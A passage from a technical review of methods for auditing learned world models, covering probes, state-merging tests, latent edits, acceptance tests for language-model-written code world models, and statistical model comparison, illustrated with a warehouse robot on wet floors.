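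In another experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider made sure that missing information couldn't explain a failure. They passed the five numbers that describe the cart and pole through up to three layers of fixed, reversible scrambling before the network received them. LeWM solved the task with zero or one layer and failed with two or three. A probe recovered positions with an error of about 0.5% after one layer and more than 1.5% after two. The network had all the information it needed, but in a form from which it couldn't learn accurate dynamics. Adding a moisture sensor to the warehouse robot would therefore not guarantee that its model learns what moisture does.

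World models seem to handle friction poorly. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* that world models tend to continue a motion without working out the forces that change it. They measured how far each predicted step departs from a simple formula for motion. When the friction changed, this measure stayed flat even though the reward collapsed. A robot's world model with this flaw could predict a normal stop on a wet floor.

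Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose simple tasks without randomness so that they could compare each model with the truth. They present the results as counterexamples to the idea that good control implies an accurate model, and leave open what happens in random, partly hidden or much larger environments. Their summary that none of the models solves its task by modelling the world faithfully seems slightly too strong, because LeWM had an LRC of 99.9% and solved CartPole when given the true state. They had to build that version of LeWM themselves because the original accepts only images.

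Their definition is also too strict for most audits, because the full-state condition rules out every deliberate abstraction, even a robot model that ignores only paint colour. The condition on dynamics can stay as it is. It requires that if the model merges two states, each action takes them to states that the model also merges, which is lumpability for a deterministic world.

### Testing which histories a model merges

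LRC doesn't show which situations a model merges. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised a test for worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. Histories that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations. If two histories lead to different states, at least one continuation must be possible after one but not the other, though the difference may take many steps to appear.

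The *compression* test takes two histories that end in the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. The *distinction* test takes two histories that end in different states and checks whether the model finds the shortest continuations that are possible after one but not the other.

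A model can pass a test that checks only one step ahead without tracking the state. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random contains no information about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

They applied the tests to transformers that had learned to give turn-by-turn directions on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. The state is the current intersection and the destination. One model learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of taxi rides, another from shortest routes calculated with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random routes. Scores in the last two columns of the table range from 0 to 1, and a perfect model scores 1.

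| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three models look excellent by the older measures. A probe can usually read the current intersection from the latent state, yet the models often allow different continuations depending on how the taxi got there. This inconsistency matters when a route is disrupted. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%, and it fell to 8% when they replaced 10%. The model trained on random routes still produced valid routes 74% of the time with three-quarters of its turns replaced. Similarly, an Othello model trained on random games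 passed both tests, while one trained on championship games failed them.

A model that treats wet and dry floors alike fails at distinction. A model that fails at compression might predict correctly when the robot enters an aisle from the loading bay but wrongly when it enters the same aisle from the charging station, so an auditor who tests one route learns little about the others. To test for either failure, the auditor needs the true list of states and rules, which she has for a board game or a street map but not for a warehouse.

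### Testing which state a model uses for new tasks

A model may also store one state and rely on another when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, fine-tune a trained network, meaning that they train it a little further, on a small dataset in which the answer depends only on the true state. They see how it answers for other inputs, and repeat this with many such datasets. If φ(x) is the true state after history x, the two scores for yes-or-no answers are

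R-IB = P(same answer for x and x′, given φ(x) = φ(x′)),

D-IB = P(different answers for x and x′, given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

On Othello, a transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning the game had therefore not made the network more likely to use the board. The network that had learned the game tended instead to group boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned another network to output the whole board, the boards it produced often had some squares wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true board.

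This is consistent with the earlier finding that probes can read the board from such networks, because a network can store the whole board and still rely on a coarser grouping for new tasks. This grouping is a state abstraction that suits the training task. A network trained only to predict the robot's next command could merge wet and dry floors for the same reason.

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.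 The same search found the correct law for a comparison model that received the true state.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace much of this failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. A linear probe recovered positions from the learned codes with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could see. When it saw only two, a probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. When it saw 100, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but a probe could now recover the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998.

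The network that saw 100 positions also predicted better. An engineer choosing by prediction error would therefore pick the model that fits ellipses, as Kepler did, over the one that computes forces, as Newton did. The ellipse model would presumably go wrong if a spacecraft fired its engine, because the earlier positions would no longer lie on the new orbit. The force model could recover once it had seen two positions after the burn. Liu and colleagues used probes and did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so they showed that the force can be read from the network but not that the network would use it for a new task.

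### Comparing recovered states with a known process

An auditor who sorts a network's latent states into groups usually has no correct grouping to compare the result with. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, provides one by training small transformers on sequences from a random process he designed. The process moves among four hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits one of six symbols at each step. In the easy version the symbols usually reveal the state, while in the hard version every state emits a similar mix of symbols.

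X sorts the network's internal states into four clusters, matches each cluster to a hidden state, and estimates transition probabilities by counting how often one cluster follows another. The middle columns of the table give the distance (KL divergence) between these probabilities and the true ones, so lower is better. For the last column, X replaces the internal state in one sequence with one from another sequence. The column shows how much more the network's prediction changes when the replacement comes from a different cluster than when it comes from the same one.

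| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled clusters | Effect of changing cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.227 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.072 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.002 |

In the easy version, an untrained network does about as well as a trained one, so the clusters mostly reflect the visible symbols and are not evidence of learning. Training clearly helps only in the medium version. In the hard version, the clusters are almost meaningless, even though the network's predictions are within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible. The best possible predictor for that version is rarely sure of the hidden state and must track four probabilities, so four separate groups describe it poorly. A model may therefore still predict well when an auditor finds no clean groups.

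Even in this test, the auditor has more help than she would in practice. X set the number of states for the clustering method to find and used the known states to label the clusters. He tested only two-layer transformers and made the replacements at a single layer. A sparse autoencoder gave slightly worse results than the raw internal states, though it might have been expected to find cleaner groups.

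### Editing one variable and watching the others

To test a causal link in a network, an auditor changes one variable in the latent state, runs the model, and checks which other variables change. Which variables should respond depends on the situation. For example, speeding up one billiard ball should change another's path only if the two collide.

Liu and Chen (2026) ran such a test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, using two simulated discs that bounce around a square arena. The network receives noisy positions and velocities and has a latent state of 192 numbers. The method has four steps.

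1. They run the network on pairs of histories that differ only in one component of one disc's velocity at a chosen moment, and record the difference between the two latent states.
2. They find a few directions in the latent state that account for most of these differences.
3. They fit a linear formula that takes the current positions and velocities and the requested change, and gives the size of the edit along each direction.
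4. They apply the edit once and let the network predict 12 steps without observations or further edits.

The edit passes if the disc follows the path the simulator gives for the new velocity and everything the change shouldn't affect stays the same. Liu and Chen compared this edit with no edit, a random edit of the same size, and an edit meant for the other disc. Four was the smallest number of directions they tried that worked. In three newly trained networks, the edit passed fully in two and fell short in the third in cases without a collision. Random edits did not reach the target in any of the three.

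Edits to position failed the specificity checks, so the method gives good evidence about velocity but none about position in this kind of network. These networks had also been trained on edited histories. In a related test, Liu and Chen changed both components of a velocity in the observations, and a network trained without edited histories made larger errors than one trained with them (0.179 against 0.130). A model trained only on ordinary logs might also respond less cleanly to edits.

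Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, tracked the edit as the network kept running. At each step they calculated how small changes in the latent state affect the next one, and used this to carry the original four directions forward. After one step, only 1–14% of the edit, measured by squared length, remained in the original directions, while 87–97% lay in the carried-forward ones. After 12 steps, the figures were 1–11% and 88–98%. An auditor who watched only the original directions would think the edit had nearly vanished, although it was still steering the disc.

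Chen and Liu tested whether the carried-forward edit still mattered by restarting the network with a linear estimate of it. This typically preserved between 74% and all of the original edit's benefit, depending on the network and on whether the discs collided. An LSTM, a different type of recurrent network, gave similar results with six directions, but that test was easier because they calculated the starting edit from the latent state of the edited history.

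The linear calculation was much less reliable for forecasting how a full-sized edit would affect the discs, with typical errors of 19% to 116% of the true change. An auditor should therefore run the network and read the predicted positions and velocities at each step. The results also don't show that the network's dynamics reduce to four numbers, because the other dimensions of the latent state help carry the edit forward.

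### Links in the network and links in the world

There is much less evidence on causal structure than on which variables a network stores. Both editing studies come from the same two researchers and use one simulated world with eight variables and laws the researchers wrote themselves. Even ten variables have 90 possible directed links, and some links, such as those from collisions, operate only in certain situations. None of these experiments maps the full set of links in a learned model.

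A complete map of the network's links could still be wrong about the world. Kori and Russo give conditions under which a model's prediction of what follows an action describes the action's effect. Every action must be possible in every relevant state, and once the model's state is known, no unrecorded factor may influence both the choice of action and the outcome. If either condition fails, the prediction may only reflect a correlation. Choosing actions at random meets the second condition.

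For example, suppose the warehouse staff slow the robot down whenever they see water, and its model has no variable for whether the floor is wet. Most slow runs in the log are then on wet floors, where stopping distances are longer, so the model underestimates how much slowing down helps. An auditor could measure how strongly the model links speed to stopping distance by editing the speed in the latent state. She would have to vary the robot's actual speed at random on wet and dry floors to find out whether that link is right.

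## Experiments on world models that AI writes as code

A code world model lists its variables by name, so auditors don't have to search for them as they do in a network. Its weakness is omitted rules, because nothing in the program shows that they are missing. Before anyone uses a code world model, it must pass an *acceptance test*, which checks it on sampled transitions. This test should catch omissions, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 show when it does and doesn't.

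### How a language model writes a world model

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates systems in which a language model predicts the next state itself from those in which it writes a program to predict it. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) built the second kind. They gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five matches between players that chose moves at random.

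1. The language model writes a Python program with a fixed set of functions. One returns the next state after a move. Others give the legal moves, what each player sees, the reward, and the odds of chance events such as card draws.
2. Software turns every transition in the records into small tests, which compare the program's states, observations, rewards and legal moves with the recorded ones.
3. When a test fails, the language model receives the error report and revises the program. The system keeps several versions and favours those that pass many tests or have had few revisions.
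4. The loop ends when a version passes every test or the budget of calls to the language model runs out.
5. A conventional search algorithm plays the game by trying out moves in the program.

Lehrach and colleagues tested a language model on ten games, four of which they invented so that they couldn't be in its training data. The model wrote correct programs for all five games without hidden information. For four of the five card and bargaining games with hidden information, its programs passed every acceptance test and then correctly predicted 98% to 100% of 10,000 new transitions. The program for gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase, still failed about a fifth of its tests after 500 calls to the model. Players that used these programs to search for moves beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of the ten games.

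The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is harder in one respect, because its small video games come with no rules at all. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had a coding agent write a Python model of each game while playing it. The agent sees only the screen, so it has to invent the state variables as well as the rules. Its program must reproduce every screen so far, and the agent regularly rewrites it to replace special cases with general rules. When the agent carries out a plan, a separate program compares each predicted screen with the real one and stops at the first mismatch, so most moves also test the model. (The agent could bypass this check, though its instructions told it to use it.)

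The agent completed 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and 8 with GPT-5.4. These scores don't show how much the world model written as code helped. As *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out, agents for this benchmark differ in many ways at once, and the benchmark's designers describe the public games as an easier demonstration set.

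### What a reader can see in the program

An auditor can read the model's variables, granularity and causal structure from its code. The variables are the fields of the state. Their types, rounding and thresholds set the granularity, so a true-or-false field for a wet floor merges damp floors with soaked ones. The functions contain the causal structure. If the line that computes the warehouse robot's stopping distance uses only its speed, payload has no effect on stopping in this model. Interventions are also exact, because the auditor can set a field to a new value and run the program. In a neural network, the auditor would first have to find which of the many dimensions encode that variable.

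But the fields don't always come from the language model, and their names can mislead. In Lehrach and colleagues' main set-up, the records contain complete states, so the tests force the program to use the fields that people had already chosen. They also tried a version in which the records show only what one player saw. There the language model could choose its own hidden variables, as Rodionov's agent does, and the tests could check only that the program reproduced that player's observations and actions. For the game Bargaining, the programs passed all of these tests on the original records but only 67% on fresh ones. Nothing in either method guarantees that a field called "floor_wet" follows the wetness of the floor. (Whether people can reliably review such code is a separate question.)

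### A program that passed the test and lost

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) deliberately gave a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, incomplete rules for a game. The game was a chess variant from Lehrach and colleagues, played on a 5 × 5 board, in which a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals survive for 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. The model's rules omitted this addition, so under them such games ended in a draw.

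Random players rarely get that far, and the rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. Games between planners reached the limit far more often, in 28% of cases in one measurement and 43% in another. (The paper also puts the share of competent games that the rule decides at about half, which is hard to square with those figures.)

The language model wrote 20 programs from the incomplete rules. Nine passed the acceptance test with 100% accuracy, and in all nine cases the sampled games contained no example of the missing rule. In ten other cases the games included an example, and the program failed. A planner using one of the nine programs scored 0.345 against a planner with the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. A planner with the true rules scored 0.499 against another with the true rules.

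Those programs may have had other small faults, so Aguilar Martín also isolated the effect of the missing rule by testing a hand-written copy of the game that lacked only that rule. It scored 0.404 over 2,400 games, compared with 0.495 in a fair match. The difference, 0.091, is the *play cost* of the omission, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.065 to 0.117. The incomplete program agreed with the true game on at least 98% of the positions its planner visited. The error barely shows in an average over positions because it affects so few of them, even though those positions decide games.

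With complete rules, all 20 programs passed, and play using them was almost as good as play using the true game. Aguilar Martín also found no such gap in several small games when the language model had all the rules. For tic-tac-toe, he checked all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play. In Connect Four, he tried adding rules that only a skilled player would trigger, but every rule that mattered strongly also came up in at least 12% of random games. So the problem arises only when competent play reaches a situation that random play almost never reaches.

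### The danger law

Suppose a rule comes up in a random game with probability r, its *rarity*. The chance that it doesn't come up in one game is 1 − r. If the test uses N independent games, the chance that it comes up in none of them is (1 − r)^N, and in that case a program without the rule passes. Multiplying by the play cost gives the expected harm from relying on the test:

danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N.

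For a play cost of 0.091 and a rarity of 2.5%:

| Sampled games | Chance that the test misses the rule | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 0.071 |
| 40 | 36% | 0.033 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.0006 |

(Aguilar Martín's own table uses a rounded play cost of 0.12, so its values are about a third higher.) A sample of 182 games brings the chance of missing this particular rule below 1%. Reaching the same level for a rule that comes up once in 10,000 games takes about 46,000 games.

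N is the number of independent games, not transitions. If one in twenty of the robot's shifts is wet and a floor stays wet or dry for a whole shift, a log of 14 shifts gives only 14 chances to see a wet floor, even if it contains thousands of stops. The chance that the log contains no wet floor is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%.

The factor (1 − rarity)^N is exact for independent games if the test rejects the program whenever the rule comes up. The play cost was measured for one game and one planner. Aguilar Martín assumes it stays constant as the rarity changes, and has some evidence for this. When he raised the move limit from 30 to 100, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%, while the share of planners' games stayed between 18% and 28%.

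He also proves that the play cost is at most the probability that the planner's search queries the faulty part of the model during a game. If the same game is played twice with the same random numbers, once with the correct model and once with the faulty one, the two games are identical until the search first queries a situation in which the models differ. The results are therefore the same unless the search makes such a query, and then they differ by at most one game. An auditor who can't measure the play cost can use this probability instead, although it may be much too high.

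### Why more examples did not repair the program

If the missing rule never comes up in the records, a program with it and a program without it give identical outputs on every record. No score based on the records can rank the correct program higher, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The language models usually failed to learn the rule even when the records showed it in use. Aguilar Martín gave them 54 real transitions in which the rule applied and up to 12 rounds of revision, but accuracy stayed at 0.959 and the rule never appeared in the code. Adding 120 artificial positions made the results worse, and the larger model's accuracy fell to 0.004. In a bigger experiment, two sizes of GPT-5.4 wrote 120 programs from the incomplete rules and saw fresh games at each revision, but none of the programs contained the rule. When the written rules included it, the smaller model coded it correctly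 on the first attempt.

His own software could have caused part of the failure, because its error reports left out the result the program should have given. He corrected this and ran 12 more attempts, but all of them still missed the rule. In nine of them, the language model fixed everything else and stopped at an accuracy of about 0.999.

Aguilar Martín concludes that language models translate rules into code but do not infer them. That seems too broad, because Rodionov's agent started with no rules and inferred enough to finish 15 games. A likelier explanation is that a language model gives the written rules more weight than the records. In one of Aguilar Martín's trials, Claude Sonnet identified the positions that didn't fit but concluded that its handling of draws already matched the specification. He tested only a few models, and newer ones may behave differently.

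The choice of examples also matters. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had a small language model write a simulation of a software team, in which unfinished work builds up as "debt" and debt causes bugs. The model's program answered all the test questions correctly when the model had the rules, but only 43% when it had just records of random actions. Two larger models did no better with those records. Random actions rarely built up enough debt to show its effect.

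In a follow-up, Schwoebel and colleagues replaced the language model with a procedure that eliminates wrong rules from a list of 108. When the procedure chose its own actions, it found the right rule after 11 transitions on average. With random actions, it never found two of the five rules they tested. For the robot, a few deliberate stops on wet, sloping and dusty floors should therefore be more informative than another month of ordinary logs.

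When a program gets 99.9% of the records right and stops improving, an engineer should check the remaining 0.1% to see whether the written rules are incomplete, instead of sending the errors back to the language model again.

### What the players can see

Acceptance tests can also miss wrong assumptions about what players can see. A transition record contains the full state, the action, the next state and the reward, but not which states look the same to a player. A code world model for a game with hidden cards needs a function for this. Two programs can produce the same transitions in every case but differ in what they let the players see, and no number of transition records can show which program is right.

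Aguilar Martín demonstrated this with masked tic-tac-toe, in which neither player can see the centre square, even after someone has played there. When the written rules mentioned the mask, the program was right about everything. When they didn't, the program still scored 1.000 on the transition test, but it was right about what a player sees in only 2% of cases, and its function for listing the states a player might be in was right in 18%.

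A program could model the effect of a wet floor perfectly but let the robot see that the floor is wet, even though its laser can't detect water. A verifier could then prove that the robot always slows down in time, but the proof would be useless for the real robot. The remedy is to record what each player or sensor observed and test the program's observations separately from its transitions. Lehrach and colleagues already do this, so the result is a warning about tests that check only transitions.

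A separate test of observations can fail for the same reason as the transition test. Aguilar Martín showed this with an artificial game called Beacon, in which each player has a secret type that determines which moves are safe. Each player must make eight safe moves, and a wrong move loses at once. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type, which the moves have revealed. He wrote a program that draws the wrong conclusion about the opponent only in this last round. Random players reach the last round once in 65,536 games, so a test on 2,000 random games found no errors in 8,156 checks. The program then lost all 1,200 games it played against a correct one.

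### Testing the states that the planner visits

Aguilar Martín's main remedy is to have the kind of planner that will use the model play some of the test games. In Beacon, he replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a planner that had the true rules. The test then found four errors and rejected the program.

He also proves a general bound for functions that infer hidden states, and the argument works equally well for transitions. Suppose the program is finished before anyone draws the test games, and the test detects an error whenever a game reaches one. If the program passes N games, then with 95% confidence the chance that another game of the same kind reaches an error is at most ln(20)/N, or about 3/N. For 2,000 random games the bound is 0.15%, but we can infer almost nothing from it about skilled play. If half of the 2,000 games come from a competent planner instead,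 the bound for that planner's games is 0.3%.

The planner's games must be varied, though. In the chess variant, two equally good planners tend to finish with equal numbers of pieces, so the missing rule seldom matters. The incomplete programs made no measurable errors on positions from games between planners with the true rules. A tester should therefore include uneven matches or compare the results of play directly, and should investigate every error instead of accepting a high average.

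The other remedy is *adversarial search*, in which a program looks for a state where the model and the true game disagree. In Beacon, a search that prioritized the deepest positions found the error after 17 states. This was an easy case because every wrong move ends the game, leaving only one path to follow. In most games the number of paths grows exponentially, and a search that stops early without finding an error does not prove that the model is correct.

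Both remedies compare the model with the true game, which Aguilar Martín had as a program. For a warehouse, the only reference is the real robot. Engineers would have to run it, with dummies in place of people, in the situations its planner tends to choose and in those found by an adversarial search. Rodionov's method of stopping at the first wrong prediction needs no separate reference, but it detects the error only after the robot has acted.

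### When a language model chooses what to merge

So far the language models have tried to reproduce a set of rules in full. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) asked one to simplify a model written in PDDL, a language for listing the facts that can be true or false and specifying which facts each action requires and changes. GPT-4o received a detailed PDDL model and a purpose in plain English, such as leaving out the view from a hotel room, and wrote a simpler model. It did each of 35 tasks five times, and human experts scored how many of the necessary changes it had made. The table shows the average score for each kind of task.

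| Kind of simplification | Example | Tasks | Necessary changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a detail | Leave out the room's view | 10 | Nearly 100% |
| Merge alternative actions | "Book a hotel" and "book an Airbnb" become "book accommodation" | 8 | 97% |
| Merge a sequence | "Enter username" and "enter password" become "log in" | 11 | 80% |
| Merge alternative sequences | Two ways of holding a workshop become one | 6 | 61% |

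For every kind except the first, the prompt included a worked example. Without one, the score for alternative actions was 91%.

In the harder tasks, GPT-4o generally handled the actions better than the facts, which are the state variables, so its errors were mostly in the state abstraction. A standard planner could still find the right plan in most of the tasks that merged a sequence, so a working plan is poor evidence that the model kept the right facts. When Banihashemi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to combine two kinds of bug fix, it sometimes merged too much and turned the drawing of a wireframe into the same vague "task".

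GPT-4o's English explanations of its choices sometimes didn't match the model it had written. A reviewer who reads only the explanation could approve a merger that isn't in the code, or miss one that is. The experts compared each answer with a reference model that was a sound abstraction, but nobody formally checked that GPT-4o's own models were sound. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The order of difficulty may still hold for newer models, since a person also has more to keep track of when merging sequences than when deleting a detail.

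### The case for verified code worlds

Schwoebel and colleagues make the strongest case for writing world models as code. In their system, a language model writes a program from declared rules. The system accepts the program if it runs and never breaks the *invariants*, conditions that must always hold, such as that no queue has negative length. A second language model can also review the program. In three small simulated worlds, they compared such programs with a language model that predicted each next state directly. The programs matched the true state at every step in all 24 runs of 20 steps, and the direct predictions did so in none.

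The direct predictions fail because small errors at each step add up. A correct program avoids this problem and also works outside the range of the data. When Schwoebel and colleagues made the numbers in the software-team world ten times larger, the program was always right, while a neural network trained on 10,000 transitions never was. A planner that used the program scored 7.5, the same as with the true rules. It scored 0 with the language model's direct predictions, below the 5.0 of a simple strategy with no model, though some of those predictions failed only because the software couldn't parse them.

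These results hold for programs whose rules are right, but Schwoebel and colleagues say their checks don't establish that the rules are right. "Verified" means that a program respects the declared invariants. When a weaker language model wrote the programs, the checks accepted every one, though none handled every case correctly. Accuracy also fell as the number of interacting rules grew. With a model of seven billion parameters, it was 100% for four rules, 53% for eight and 15% for sixteen. Larger models can presumably handle more. The method also needs a state that people can describe in symbols, and it doesn't cover converting camera images into those symbols, which a robot would have to do to decide whether a shiny floor is wet.

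Users seldom have the true rules to compare with, so Schwoebel and colleagues suggest having a language model write the program several times and checking where the versions disagree. In their tests with 30 programs, the majority answer was always right, so disagreement with it identified every error. They warn that this method fails when all the programs share a mistake. A gap in the written rules can produce a shared mistake. For example, 30 braking models written from rules that omit water would agree on every stop, including stops on wet roads.

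## Statistical comparison of models that use different variables

An auditor can learn more by comparing models if different people built them with different variables. If two such models make different predictions for the same situation, something that one of them leaves out or assumes probably matters there. Thirty braking programs written from the same incomplete rules would predict the same result for every stop, so she would learn little by comparing them.

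*Epidemics on contact networks* (2012) suggests finding the cause of a disagreement between two models by writing both in one general framework, then looking for the smallest set of changes that makes them agree. For example, in a freshly mopped aisle, a robot model without a floor variable predicts a stopping distance of 0.5 m, and a model with one predicts 2.5 m. Setting the second model's floor to "dry" everywhere makes the two agree, so the disagreement comes from the floor variable.

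### A target that both models predict

A fair comparison needs an outcome that both models predict and that someone can measure. A model with a floor variable also predicts whether the next floor will be wet. Scoring it on that as well would penalize it for a prediction that the other model never makes. The auditor should instead score both on stopping distance. If nobody recorded the floor, the richer model has to average over it:

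P(long stop) = P(wet) · P(long | wet) + P(dry) · P(long | dry).

Scoring each model on how well it predicts its own variables is a mistake, because a model that merges all states into one always predicts its next state correctly. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) prove that a less extreme abstraction, which merges two states with different best actions, can also predict its own labels better than the true abstraction predicts its own, whatever the agent does. The data the agent collects while using this abstraction never refute it, and the agent's losses grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

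### Forty short stops

Suppose a log contains 40 stops, all short. Model A has no floor variable and always predicts a short stop. In model B, each stop has an unknown probability w of being on a wet floor, where stops are long. B's prior for w is uniform from 0 to 1.

Bayesian comparison scores each model M by the probability it gave to the data in advance, averaged over its unknown quantities:

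P(data | M) = ∫ P(data | w, M) p(w | M) dw.

A assigns 40 short stops a probability of 1. B assigns them ∫₀¹ (1 − w)⁴⁰ dw = 1/41, because it also assigns some probability to logs with long stops. The evidence therefore favours A, the model without the safety-relevant variable, by 41 to 1. If the next stop is long, the probability of the whole log falls to 0 under A, which refutes A, and to 1/1,722 under B.

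The figure of 41 depends on what B assumes about the floors and on how people collected the log.

| Log and assumptions | Score of A | Score of B | Evidence for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 independent short stops, any w equally likely | 1 | 1/41 | 41 to 1 |
| The same log, but B assumes that w is at most 10% | 1 | 0.24 | About 4 to 1 |
| Four shifts of 10 short stops, with each floor wet or dry for a whole shift | 1 | 1/5 | 5 to 1 |
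| 40 short stops that engineers made only on dry floors | 1 | 1 | Even |

In the last row, B also expects only short stops, so the log provides no evidence about whether the floor matters. An auditor who didn't know how the days were chosen would use the first row and count the engineers' caution as evidence against the floor variable.

The arithmetic in the first row is correct, but it measures only how well each model predicted that log. The safety officer also needs to know what happens in conditions the log may not contain, so a good fit to past data can't justify leaving a variable out. An overrun is also much worse than an unnecessary slowdown. Suppose A and B were equally likely at the start. After the 40 stops, B has a probability of 1/42, and if B is right, the next stop is long with probability 1/42, so the overall chance of a long stop is 1 in 1,764. Ignoring the floor makes sense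 only if an overrun is less than 1,764 times as bad as slowing down for one run, which is unlikely if the overrun could hit a person.

### Choosing between a coarse and a fine abstraction

Statistical tests of abstractions make a similar trade-off. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider two abstractions, one finer than the other in the sense defined earlier. They bound the reward lost by planning with an abstraction:

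loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ)² × (approximation error + estimation error),

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to reward one step later. Approximation error comes from merging states that behave differently. Estimation error comes from having too few records, and it shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of records for the least-recorded pair of merged state and action. A coarse abstraction has more records per state, so it can be the better choice when data are scarce.

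The test has three steps.

1. Fit the coarse model and calculate its Q-values.
2. Update those Q-values once, using rewards and transitions estimated with the finer abstraction.
3. Choose the finer abstraction if the largest change is more than twice its estimation error. Otherwise choose the coarse one.

With high probability, the bound on the loss is then within a factor of about 1/(1 − γ) of the bound for the better of the two abstractions. Neither abstraction has to be perfect, and the method extends to a chain of successive refinements. It doesn't cover the floor model and the payload model, because neither refines the other. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the records are independent samples and that the sampling can reach every state and action.

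A log that contains only stops on dry floors violates that last assumption. The finer abstraction has a wet state with no records, so n is 0, the estimation error is infinite, and the test always selects the model without a floor variable. That may be sensible for someone who wants the most reward from a small dataset, but an auditor should take the result to mean that wet-floor data is needed.

### Detecting a variable that nobody has named

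Most methods for checking a model need someone to suggest the missing variable, but a test of the *Markov property* doesn't. It checks whether the past still helps predict what comes next once the current state and action are known. For example, the past still helps in the robot model without a floor variable when floors stay wet for a whole shift.

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, train two predictors to test whether the current state contains everything relevant from the past. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other works backwards to the previous state and action. If the current state does contain everything relevant, the two predictors' errors are unrelated and their product averages zero. The test repeats this for many random functions of the states and for several time gaps, and rejects the model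 if any average is too far from zero. It still works if one predictor is inaccurate, as long as the other is accurate.

Shi and colleagues applied the test to eight weeks of hourly records of blood glucose, meals, exercise and insulin from six people with diabetes. It rejected models that used the last one, two or three hours of records, but not one that used four (p = 0.068, against a threshold of 0.01). They also applied it to a simulated game in which a tiger hides behind one of two doors and a listener hears the correct side 70% of the time. When the records contained only the sounds, the test rejected the model in well over half of the runs at nearly all settings, at a 10% significance level. When they added the tiger's true position to the state, rejections fell to about the rate expected by chance.

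An auditor could run this test on the robot's log without having thought of floors. She would learn that something is missing but not what. The test guarantees only that the rate of false alarms approaches the chosen level as the data grow, provided that the predictors become accurate fast enough and actions depend only on the recorded state. The second condition fails if staff slow the robot down whenever they see water. The test will miss a puddle that affects a single stop, and it can't find any effect of water in a log without wet floors.

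### The cost of certifying an abstraction

Gathering more evidence can be expensive or dangerous. In *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, Huang (2026) calculates the minimum loss an agent must incur to find out whether its abstraction is adequate. Huang counts an abstraction as adequate if using it instead of the full history doesn't raise the lowest achievable expected loss, so the situations in each merged group must share a best action. A model without a floor variable is therefore adequate for emergency braking, but it is adequate for choosing a speed only if water on the floor doesn't change the best speed.

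The agent has a list of possible worlds, including the true one, i. It picks actions, observes the results, and must eventually answer correctly with probability at least 1 − δ. The lowest expected loss is about C ln(1/δ) for small δ, so reducing the allowed error from 10% to 1% roughly doubles the cost. C is the smallest value of

Σ_a g(a) n_a, subject to Σ_a n_a KL(K_i^a ‖ K_j^a) ≥ 1 for every world j with the opposite answer.

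Here g(a) is the loss from trying action a once, n_a is how often to try it, and the KL divergence measures how much the distribution of its results differs between the two worlds.

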